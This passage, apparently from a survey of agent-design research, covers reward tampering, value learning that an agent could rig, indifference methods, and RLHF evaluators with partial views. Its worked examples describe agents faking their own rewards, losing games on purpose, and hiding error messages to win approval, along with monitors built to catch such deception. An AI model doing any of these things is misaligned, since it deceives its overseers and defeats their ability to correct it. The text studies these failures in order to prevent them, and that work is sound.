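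Everitt and Hutter suggest a way to build utility functions with a small ε without finding the sensors in the model. The agent represents the state as a long string of bits, and the utility function applies the same small scoring rule to every stretch of $k$ bits and adds up the results. A delusion that occupies only a small part of the string can then add only a little to the total. This works if the string is laid out roughly as the world is, and if the designers care about all parts of the world about equally. A goal such as making many people happy meets the second condition, because each place with a happy person in it counts the same, but a robot's goal of cleaning one particular room does not.

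Everitt and Hutter report that Hibbard considers model-based utility functions different in spirit from functions of the inner state. They think much the same argument against wireheading applies to both.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea to ordinary reinforcement learning. Many agents already summarise their history in a *belief state*, which might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal activity of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues propose giving the reward function this belief state instead of the latest observation, so that observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

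One experiment tests this in a version of the grid world where the agent sees only four squares. By stepping on a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond to its view. A reward function that counts visible diamonds in the goal area is highest if the agent fills its view with fakes and then walks to the goal. The agent's beliefs are harder to distort this way. Its first observations are accurate, and adding a fifth fake clears its view again, so a model predicts future observations better if it tracks where the real diamonds are.

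The remedy works only if two conditions hold. First, the reward function must interpret the belief states correctly, since otherwise the agent can look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. Second, observations must sometimes reveal whether the agent has made progress on the task, because a model trained to predict observations need not represent progress that never shows up in them.

The reward function can encourage the agent to look for such evidence by giving reward only when the agent is confident that the task is complete. Suppose the reward is 1 if the robot's belief that the room is clean is at least 0.95, and 0 otherwise. A robot that has cleaned with an 80% chance of success gets no reward until it checks. If it checks with a perfect camera, its expected reward is 0.8. Hibbard's weighted average does not by itself provide this incentive to observe.

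But a threshold also brings back a mild form of tampering. If the robot smears its lens so that a fifth of dirty rooms look clean, it sees a clean-looking image with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. Its belief that the room is clean is then 0.8/0.84, just over the 0.95 threshold, so it is rewarded slightly more often than if it had looked properly. No evidence could raise the probability of reward above 0.8/0.95, or about 0.842, and this limit approaches 0.8 as the threshold approaches 1.

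Further training can cause a different problem by changing how the model represents the world. For example, a model might at first represent 90% confidence that the room is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and later represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first representation would then encourage the robot to make the room dirty. As with changes to the reward function, an agent that foresees this may protect its present model from further training, but an agent that plans as if its present model would govern all its later choices has no reason to. This assumes that the reward function is fixed and that nothing outside the agent responds to the contents of its model.

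Hibbard's agent faces this conflict too. It should recompute its model and its utility function as it learns, but its current utility function may favour removing those updates. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes this as an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and proposes other architectures to avoid it.

Some current reinforcement learning methods also average over beliefs, for reasons that have little to do with tampering. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) considers agents that track their progress through a task with a *reward machine*, a small chart of stages that gives a reward for moving from one stage to the next. When its detectors are unreliable, the agent can't be sure which stage it has reached, so it weights the reward for each possible move by the probability that the move took place, much as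 Hibbard's formula weights the possible records.

### Models fitted to observations

All these designs assume that the model is right about the things the utility function scores. But the formula for $q_0$ depends only on how well a program predicts the observations and how short it is, so it doesn't favour a program for being accurate about dirt the camera never sees.

Suppose the robot can sweep crumbs behind a cabinet that nobody ever moves. In one model the crumbs stay there, and in another, anything that goes behind the cabinet ceases to exist. The two models predict the same images, so the robot cannot tell them apart by observation and uses the shorter one. If that is the second model, sweeping the crumbs behind the cabinet has a utility of 1, while cleaning them up properly, which succeeds with probability 0.8, has an expected utility of only 0.8. The robot therefore hides the crumbs,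 without having deceived itself or touched its sensors.

Keeping a single model makes this worse. If the second model is one bit shorter, an agent that averaged over both would give it a probability of two thirds. Hiding the crumbs would then be worth 0.67, so the robot would clean. Everitt and Hutter note that Hibbard's argument against wireheading also applies to mixtures of models, so designers could average over models without losing the main benefit. Averaging helps only if the correct model keeps a reasonable share of the probability. If the second model were ten bits shorter, the correct model's share would be about 0.1%.

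Experiments with neural networks suggest that the worry is realistic. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet, which is a simple function of the masses and the distance. Its force predictions were poor. They searched for formulas that described its answers on five sets of solar systems and found five different laws, none of which was Newton's and three of which did not involve distance.

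Their results for the board game Othello are closer to the robot's case. They trained networks on lists of moves, and about 90% of the moves the networks ranked highest were legal. But when they trained such a network further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, though the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training required. A utility function that counted black discs in the network's output would therefore often have scored the wrong board.

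These tests measure what a network picks up when it learns a new task from a few examples, so they do not rule out that the network represents the correct state somewhere. But a designer who used examples to attach a utility function to a trained network would be doing much the same thing, and could expect similar errors.

This failure can be avoided. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the planetary result partly to the way the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had only roughly learned which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave it continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that it would tolerate its own small errors. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it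 represented Newton's forces.

The ellipse model and the force model both predict orbits, so a designer who looked only at predictions could not tell which one the network had learned. Only the force model contains the forces that a utility function might refer to. Liu and colleagues knew what they were looking for and that, in mechanics, the next position depends only on the last few positions. A designer who wants a model to represent a person's health has less prior knowledge to use.

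*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a study of how an AI system might learn to care for people and continue doing so, has the same limit. It defines care by the actual state of the person being cared for, and tests this definition against falsified reports and hidden observations. The resulting rule for preserving care requires a system that can already judge what someone needs and how an action would affect them. Whether a large model forms an internal description that would let it make these judgments is an open question.

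### Delusions the agent cannot recognise

A wrong model may also contain a delusion that the agent cannot detect. Suppose someone tapes the photograph over the robot's lens before switching it on for the first time. Every image the robot receives shows a clean room, and the simplest explanation is that the room is always clean. The agents in Hibbard's examples could distinguish the world from the display because they had seen the display both with and without interference, but this robot has only seen the photograph. Its utility function correctly refers to the room, but its model describes the room as it appears in the photograph.

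Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents without one will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves trying to dry their hair.

A bad model harms any agent that plans with it, including a reward agent, but the comparison with the pistol makes the errors look more random than they are. If an agent compares a thousand plans and its model badly overstates the value of one, the agent will tend to choose that one. Planning therefore selects for errors that overstate a plan's value, just as choosing the highest proxy score selects for large errors in the proxy. A better model has fewer such errors, but a more thorough search is more likely to find those that remain.

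## Can an agent learn values from evidence it could falsify?

To write a model-based utility function, a designer must know the goal and describe it. In *value learning*, the agent does part of this work. It starts with a probability for each of many candidate utility functions and updates these probabilities on evidence such as rewards or human behaviour. Dewey proposed the idea in the paper that introduced the observation-utility maximiser.

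Suppose the cleaning robot's owner wants either the kitchen or the hallway cleaned, with equal probability. Cleaning the right room has a utility of 1, and asking which room it is subtracts 0.1. If the robot averaged the two possible utility functions into one fixed function, cleaning either room would have a utility of 0.5, and asking first would lower that to 0.4. A value learner instead scores each outcome with the probabilities it will have after hearing the answer. Asking first then has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the value learner asks.

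Scoring outcomes this way gives the agent a reason to learn, but it can also give the agent a reason to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it is learning new ones. It may therefore prefer to learn some values rather than others, and try to manipulate the learning process.

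### Why a value learner may still fake its reward

Everitt and Hutter study this problem with an agent that takes one action, receives one reward and uses the reward to learn its utility function. The agent has two sets of beliefs. As before, $B(s\mid a)$ and $B(r\mid s)$ are its predictions of the state and of the reward it will receive. Its beliefs about value start from a prior $C(u)$ over candidate utility functions. An honest reward equals the true utility of the state, so a reward $r$ in state $s$ rules out every candidate that gives $s$ a different number. Bayes' rule then scales up the probabilities of the remaining candidates so that they add up to 1:

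$$C(u\mid s,r)=\begin{cases}C(u)/C(r\mid s)&\text{if }u(s)=r\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C(r\mid s)$ is the total prior probability of the candidates with $u(s)=r$. The value of an action is the utility the agent expects after this update:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s).$$

The last sum averages the utility of $s$ over the candidates that survive the update. But every surviving candidate gives $s$ a utility of exactly $r$, so the average is $r$, and the formula becomes the reward agent's:

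$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r=V^{\mathrm{RL}}(a).$$

The agent cares only about the state of the world and follows Bayes' rule, yet it makes the same choices as a reward maximiser. This happens because $B(r\mid s)$ accounts for any sensor tampering, while the update treats every reward as untampered.

In a chess example, an agent can reach a neutral position or lose, and it can set its reward sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but $u_1$ assigns −1 to losing and $u_2$ assigns 1. The agent gives $u_1$, which is correct, a probability of 2/3 and $u_2$ a probability of 1/3. If it loses and fixes its sensor at 1, the reward will rule out $u_1$ and leave the agent certain that losing was the goal. It therefore values this plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0, and loses on purpose.

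### The consistency constraint

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent to actions that keep its two sets of beliefs consistent. For every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action may lead to, the action must satisfy

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The left side is the probability that the agent will receive $r$, and the right side is the probability that the state is really worth $r$. In the losing position with the sensor fixed at 1, for $r = 1$ the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/3, so the constraint excludes that plan.

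Under the constraint, the agent can't expect its action to shift its beliefs about value in any particular direction. A candidate $u$ survives only if the reward turns out to be $u(s)$, which has probability $B(u(s)\mid s)$, and its own probability then rises to $C(u)/C(u(s)\mid s)$. The constraint makes the two probabilities of $u(s)$ equal, so they cancel, and the expected probability of $u$ after the update is

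$$B(u(s)\mid s)\cdot\frac{C(u)}{C(u(s)\mid s)}=C(u).$$

Substituting this into the agent's value gives the theorem:

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward has dropped out, as it does for a utility agent.

| Plan | Value without the constraint | Value under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position, sensor honest | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, sensor honest | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

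An agent can still learn values from evidence it could falsify. Everitt and Hutter compare learning values to looking for milk in a fridge. Faking the reward is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Deciding to look should not change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. They adapted this principle from Armstrong, who calls it the conservation of expected ethics.

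An agent that maximised the final formula directly, with its latest probabilities in place of $C(u)$, would have a utility function that changed each time it learned something. As explained earlier, this would give it a reason to stop itself learning. The constrained agent has no such reason, because it scores outcomes by what it will believe later.

Designers need to query the agent's probabilities, but they do not have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the sensors in the agent's model. They also need a prior $C$ that agrees with $B$ wherever the sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating this prior from a few states known to be safe. In each of these states, the predicted probability of a reward must equal the total prior probability of the candidate utility functions that assign that reward, which gives a set of linear equations for $C(u)$.

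They tested this in a toy model with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The states combined five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent recovered $C(u)$ accurately from two safe states, and under most settings the constraint allowed it to choose only states with an honest sensor. The experiment confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the agent could move directly to any state, and its designers had supplied the complete list of candidates.

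The theorem covers a single action and a single reward, and it assumes that at least one consistent action exists and that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. Even then, the constraint removes the motive for tampering but does not prevent it. In the neutral position the untampered reward is always 0, so fixing the sensor at 0 satisfies the constraint. And if the candidates include the function described earlier that scores the state of the sensors, no reward will be evidence against it, because it agrees with every reward the agent receives, faked or not.

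### When the reward is wrong by accident

Sensors often fail without anyone meaning them to. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $c_s$ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

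$$\hat R(s)=c_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward an agent loses by comparison with one that knew the true environment from the start.

If every true reward function and every corruption is possible, no agent has a much lower worst-case regret than the worst agent. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes cakes. The true rewards may match these observations, or they may be the reverse. A robot that spends $x$ of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking has a regret of $100-x$ in the first case and $x$ in the second, so its worst-case regret is at least 50. No policy can have a regret above 100, so choosing the best policy instead of the worst at most halves the worst-case regret.

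The general proof works the same way. Every world has a mirror image with true rewards $1-\dot R(s)$ and a corruption that produces the same observations. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards $G$ and $G'$ over $t$ steps add up to $t$. If $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest totals possible in the first world, the highest in the mirror world is $t-m$. The two regrets add up to

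$$(M-G)+(t-m-G')=M-m,$$

which is the largest regret possible in either world. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be half of it or more. The result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, since it means that no method can succeed without some assumption about the corruption.

Mild assumptions are not enough either. Suppose the robot can reach any of ten places and stay there, knows that at most two have corrupt rewards, and knows that many are good. A value learner that treats observed reward only as evidence will visit them all and settle in the one that seems best. But it could make the same observations in a world where that place has a true reward of 0.1 and another has a true reward of 1, so it would get 0.9 less true reward per step than it could. This is a worst case, and an agent with an accurate prior will do well on average, but it shows that pursuing the true reward does not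 help an agent that cannot check its evidence.

Searching less thoroughly for the best place can limit the damage. Suppose there are 100 places, at most five are corrupt, and at least 50 have a true reward of 0.5 or more. If the robot settles at random in one of the places where it observes a reward of at least 0.5, its chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 5 in 50, or 10%. Everitt and colleagues call this approach *quantilisation* and find that it helps when good places greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

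### Evidence from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets evidence about a state's value only by visiting that state, even when the state corrupts the evidence. The robot learns the value of standing in the shower only by standing there, where its sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues' main remedy is *decoupled* data, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. This data can come from sources such as a supervisor's actions, stories about what people value, and occasional careful evaluations by a person.

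Suppose the robot can hear reports of what showering is worth in three places, at most one of which corrupts the reports heard there. It hears 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen and the hallway. If the true value were 1, both the kitchen and the hallway would be corrupt, so the value must be 0. With reports from only the shower and the kitchen, the robot could not tell which was wrong.

If at most $q$ places are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a place known to be safe or from more than $2q$ places. With more than $2q$ places, a majority vote always gives the right answer. If the agent can observe every state's reward in one of these ways, and can travel between all the states, it can learn the whole reward function in a finite expected time. The average regret of an agent that aims at true reward then approaches zero.

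A vote corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. If the owner wrongly believes a cleaning product is harmless, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that people's systematic errors call for different assumptions. The designers must also know an upper limit on the number of corrupt places, which is harder to set if the agent can create new ones.

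### Choosing which lesson to learn

An agent may also influence what it learns by choosing whom to ask, even if it receives no false evidence. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career goal a parent suggests. The child can ask either parent, and each will answer "banker" or "doctor". Being a banker brings a reward of 10 under the "banker" reward function, while being a doctor brings only 1 under the "doctor" reward function.

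| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | Settles the goal when they disagree, without changing the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Settles the goal | Riggable |

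A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if learning the reward function $R$ amounts to discovering a fact about the environment $\mu$. For every complete history $h$,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

It is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities, is the same for every policy $\pi$. From the start, for example, the sum

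$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must not depend on $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse holds only in a weaker sense: for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions, provided the set of environments is large enough.

A riggable learning process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. A child who knows what both parents will say asks her anyway, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues built a small grid world from this example, in which each move reduces the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because the banker's reward still counted for half as long as it didn't ask. It went straight to the money, which it valued at 4.9.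 It got −0.1 under the doctor's reward function, which it knew it would learn if it asked.

An agent can still gain by manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that makes it get 1 if the other colour wins instead. The chance that the reward will be for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent wins half its games when it tries to win, and can always lose on purpose, pressing the switch raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 1.

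Everitt and Hutter's constraint seems open to a similar problem when an agent acts more than once. Suppose that, in their losing position, the two candidate utility functions are equally likely and the agent swaps the rewards 1 and −1. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the constraint allows the swap, but the agent then learns the wrong utility function. This does no harm if the agent acts only once, but an agent with moves left could exploit it. Everitt and Hutter leave the extension to sequences of actions open.

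Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the function itself. If it must instead maximise the function someone *would have* written if nobody had switched the agent on, writing its own achieves nothing. More generally, designers choose a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. In the grid world, the default was to ask the mother. When each parent's answer was random and independent, the counterfactual agent earned an average of 5.0 by the mother's standard, while the ordinary agent, which asked the father because he was closer, earned 2.45.

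The disadvantage is that the designers must settle the learning process in advance. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Making the process unriggable may therefore also prevent people from correcting the agent later.

### Making an agent indifferent

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes ways to change an agent's incentives without having to understand its whole reward function. In its main example, a robot at a concert is supposed to give wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone who has one. Humans check 1% of the visitors. The robot gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks.

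The designers can instead base the reward for drinks on whether the visitor *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's identity card. This depends only on the visitor's age, so handing out extra wristbands no longer increases the reward. The robot doesn't have to check all the cards. It gives wristbands and drinks to the people it believes are adults.

Another method makes an agent act as if some event could never happen. If an agent gets the same reward whatever it does when a coin lands heads, it will plan as though the coin always landed tails. Similarly, the designers can give the robot a constant reward for every visitor whom no human checks. The robot then behaves as if humans checked everyone. This works only if the agent can't affect the probability of the event.

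A third method lets designers replace an agent's reward function without giving it a reason to resist. When the change comes, the agent receives a one-off correction equal to

$$(\text{expected future reward under the old function})-(\text{expected future reward under the new one}).$$

Suppose the wristband robot expects 10 under the old function. Under the new one it expects 4, or 7 if it hands out extra wristbands first. The correction is 6 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the total is 10 either way. The robot therefore has no reason to prepare for the change or prevent it.

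But an indifferent agent does not protect the arrangement either. It would lose nothing if something deleted the correction, and it has no reason to repair a broken switch that its designers need. It would have a reason to protect the arrangement only if it wanted people to be able to correct it.

### When the evidence is a person's judgement

If the evidence comes from people, an agent can falsify it by changing what they believe, want or do, even without lying. For example, Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password and benefits when the user enters the right one. It therefore has an incentive to tell the user the password.

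Many language models learn from people's judgements through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward function that predicts their choices, and training adjusts the model to maximise that function. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people comparing outputs see only part of what the model did.

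They consider an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with a visible error −1, and a failure with a hidden error −2 because it is harder to repair. Half of all attempts succeed, so the assistant's expected value is 0.5 if it leaves errors visible and 0 if it hides them. The evaluator sees only a log. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, worth −2, and a 75% chance that the assistant did not try, worth 0. The evaluator therefore values a hidden failure at −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 for leaving them visible, so training favours the assistant that hides its errors.

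Write $J(\pi)$ for the true value of a policy, $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ for its value as the evaluator sees it, and $\Delta(\pi)$ for $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$. If $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ looks best and $\pi^*$ is best, then $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}})\ge J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi^*)$, and rearranging gives

$$\Delta(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}})-\Delta(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}).$$

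A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's errors favour it over the best policy by at least the difference in their true values. In the example, the errors favour the worse policy by 0.75, and its true value is 0.5 lower.

The errors can favour a policy because the evaluator overestimates it more or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* if it also makes the policy look better, and the second *overjustification* if it comes at the expense of true value. An example of overjustification is an assistant that prints a long log nobody wants, to prove to a sceptical evaluator that the installation succeeded. Lang and colleagues prove that when the state determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that looks worse. Neither definition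 requires the assistant to intend to deceive anyone.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

The designers could try to interpret feedback based on what the evaluator believed. If the evaluator approves of a silent log because they think the assistant changed nothing, their approval is evidence that changing nothing is acceptable, not that hidden failures are. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, this correction led to the best policy three times, once partly by luck, while ordinary RLHF never did.

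The correction may leave the goal ambiguous even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the evaluator. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. Feedback therefore can't determine how the evaluator values each case separately, and a reward function that strongly favours hiding errors may still fit all the feedback.

It is also unrealistic to describe an evaluator's beliefs about everything an AI system might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people judge behaviour by a limited number of features. In one example, an evaluator rates four code samples by their vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One sample has a vulnerability, but the evaluator believes that none does. The ratings therefore contain no information about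 how bad a vulnerability would be, and a function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings perfectly.

Adding one sample with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator scores plain valid code 1 and the new sample, which is otherwise the same, −4. A vulnerability then counts for −5. The designers can use this number to score the sample that the evaluator misjudged, as long as they know what the evaluator believed about each sample. In general, the feedback is sufficient if every possible behaviour's true features are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed the samples had.

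Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the evaluator can replace an exact one if it can represent every goal the exact model can, along with the feedback that goes with each goal, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this. The model would help only if those representations included the features that matter to people.

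An evaluator who sees everything may still misjudge what will happen next, a problem that *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes from partial observability. For example, a customer might rate a chatbot's advice highly and only later find that the product it recommended doesn't work. *RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences before asking for feedback. The feedback can then be no more reliable than the simulation.

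### Using other systems to inform the evaluator

An evaluator who knows less than the systems being judged may still be able to reward honesty by comparing their answers. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a person who sees two systems' answers to the same question and rewards the system that seems better informed. Truthful answers can be in both systems' interest, even if neither is perfectly informed, as long as the weaker system's information is a suitably noisy version of the stronger one's. It matters that the person chooses which system to reward, instead of rewarding each according to how informed it seems. The model does not show whether training would lead systems to answer truthfully. It also assumes the person wants to find the better-informed system, which is a narrower aim than finding the more useful answer.

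*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that sees everything the agent did and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations. A confirmed accusation earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty, while a false one counts against the monitor. In the installation example, hiding errors raises the agent's average reward by 0.25 per attempt, but half of those attempts end in a hidden failure. If the monitor always catches these failures, any penalty above 0.5 for each one makes honesty the better policy.

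A proof shows that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, the agent can do no better than to be honest and the monitor no better than to be accurate, and that every stable outcome has an honest agent and an accurate monitor. The guarantee still holds if the verifier makes small errors, provided the penalties outweigh the gains from deception. In experiments with language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also raised the rate of completing tasks without deception, by 15.3% for web search and 39.8% for online shopping. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. However, the verifier in these experiments was also a language model, and the guarantee would no longer hold if an agent learned to mislead it often enough.

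### Influence over an imagined source

An agent can influence the source of its values even if that source is hypothetical. If the ideal society in Demski's earlier example would build a copy of the agent that could take control of the deliberation, the society's choice depends on the agent's policy, even though that choice seems to be a fact the agent can only discover. The process is then riggable without anyone tampering with a sensor or misleading a living person.

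One repair, based on the envelope, is to ask what the society would choose if it never built the agent. This removes the copy's influence but changes the question, since the society may need advanced AI to deliberate well. If the society builds another powerful system instead, that system might take control of the deliberation in the same way. Demski's suggestion that the agent should ignore such influence is closer to the indifference methods. It would also need a way to distinguish this influence from ordinary learning, which changes the agent's estimate of its utility function too.

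## Can an agent serve a quantity it never observes?

An agent may be unable to observe its goal even when the goal doesn't involve an imagined society. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, so she has to act on what she expects it to be. An artificial agent in her position would calculate that expectation from its history. This suggests an objection to the distinction between reward and utility. If a utility maximiser maximises a number calculated from its history, we could call that number its reward.

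### Rewriting a utility function as a reward

*Utility versus Reward function* shows how to do the rewriting. Choose any default policy, such as doing nothing. Let $V(h_m)$ be the expected utility, given the history $h_m$ of the first $m$ steps, if the agent follows the default policy from then on. The reward at step $m$ is the change in this number:

$$r_m=V(h_m)-V(h_{m-1}).$$

When we add up the rewards for a life of $n$ steps, the intermediate values cancel and leave $V(h_n)-V(h_0)$. The agent cannot change $V(h_0)$. After the last step the default policy has no actions left to choose, so $V(h_n)$ is the expected utility given the complete history. An agent that maximises total reward therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility.

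For example, the earlier robot cleans and then looks through a camera that is right 90% of the time. Its first reward is 0.8, the chance that cleaning succeeds. If the image looks clean, the probability of a clean room rises to 0.97, so the second reward is 0.17. If the image looks dirty, the probability falls to 0.31, so the second reward is −0.49.

The rewriting can fail for an agent that never stops acting. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent always chooses action *a* and 0 if it ever chooses *b*, and the default policy always chooses *b*. Then $V$ is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to avoid *b*. A default policy of always choosing *a* would work, because the first *b* would then bring a reward of −1. The essay proves that any default policy works if events far enough in the future hardly affect the utility. Even then, the rewards may have to grow without limit.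 If choosing *a* at step $i$ adds $1/i^2$ to the utility, and the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the reward for choosing *a* at step 200 must exceed 30,000.

The equivalence also assumes that the agent calculates every expected value exactly, which no real agent can do. The objection still mostly holds despite these qualifications, because the same actions are best under both objectives. The rewriting gives the robot no reason to cover its lens, since the robot calculates this reward from its whole history, including the act of covering the lens.

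### What the rewriting hides

In Kosoy's version of the rewriting, the agent receives at each step the expected value of the unseen reward given its history so far. Every policy has the same expected total reward as before, but the regret changes because it also depends on how well an agent that knew the true environment would do.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each step. Under one hypothesis, the left button puts the world in a good state, worth 1, and the right button puts it in a bad state, worth 0. Under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent considers the hypotheses equally likely and receives the same observation whatever happens.

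| | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the first hypothesis is true | 1 | 0 |
| Value if the second hypothesis is true | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value given any history | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whatever the agent does, it earns 0.5 per step on average. An agent that knew the true hypothesis would earn 1, so the regret is 0.5 per step forever. The rewritten reward is an average over both hypotheses, so it is 0.5 at every step, even for an agent that knows what the buttons do, and the regret is 0.

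We can add a third button that reveals which hypothesis is true but leaves the world in the bad state for that step. A sensible agent presses it once and earns 1 per step from then on, so its total regret is 1, however long it runs. In the rewritten problem its regret is again 0, because even the informed agent must press the third button before the rewritten reward can rise above 0.5. The rewritten problem therefore gives zero regret both for a goal the agent can learn by giving up one step's reward and for a goal it can never learn.

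This makes no difference to an agent that already plans perfectly, but it matters to designers, who judge a learning algorithm by whether its regret per step falls towards zero with experience. In the original example, without the third button, an algorithm that pressed the two buttons at random forever would pass this test under the rewritten reward without learning anything. Kosoy adds that the rewritten reward is a more complicated function, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to handle it.

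### Rewards that an experiment could detect

The agent with two buttons cannot learn its goal because the good and bad states lead to the same observations whatever it does. Kosoy compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition make no difference to anything in the world.

Kosoy addresses this by assigning rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state specifies the probabilities of all future observations under every policy the agent might follow from now on. If two situations give the same probabilities under every policy, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. The good and bad states in the example become one instrumental state, so the agent can no longer be given a goal that ranks one above the other.

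The reward function must also be *affine*, which means that the reward of a mixture of states is the weighted average of their rewards. To see why, suppose a machine has two buttons that may light a lamp, and the agent can press only one of them, once. An instrumental state is then a pair $(x,y)$, the probabilities that the lamp lights when the agent presses the first or the second button. Compare two ways of setting up the machine:

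- A coin toss decides whether both buttons work or neither does.
- A coin toss decides which one of the two buttons works.

In both cases, each button lights the lamp with probability one half. No single press can distinguish the two cases, so both are the state $(0.5, 0.5)$. A reward of $xy$, which is 1 when both buttons work, would have an expected value of 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. The agent would again care about a difference it could never detect. An affine reward, $a+bx+cy$, gives both cases the same expected value.

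Kosoy also requires the reward function to be continuous, so that differences in what the agent would observe in the distant future change the reward only slightly. Every reward function $R$ that meets these conditions and has values from 0 to 1 then corresponds to an experiment. There is a policy $\pi$ that is certain to finish in every environment, and a bounded rule $r$ for scoring the resulting history $h$, such that

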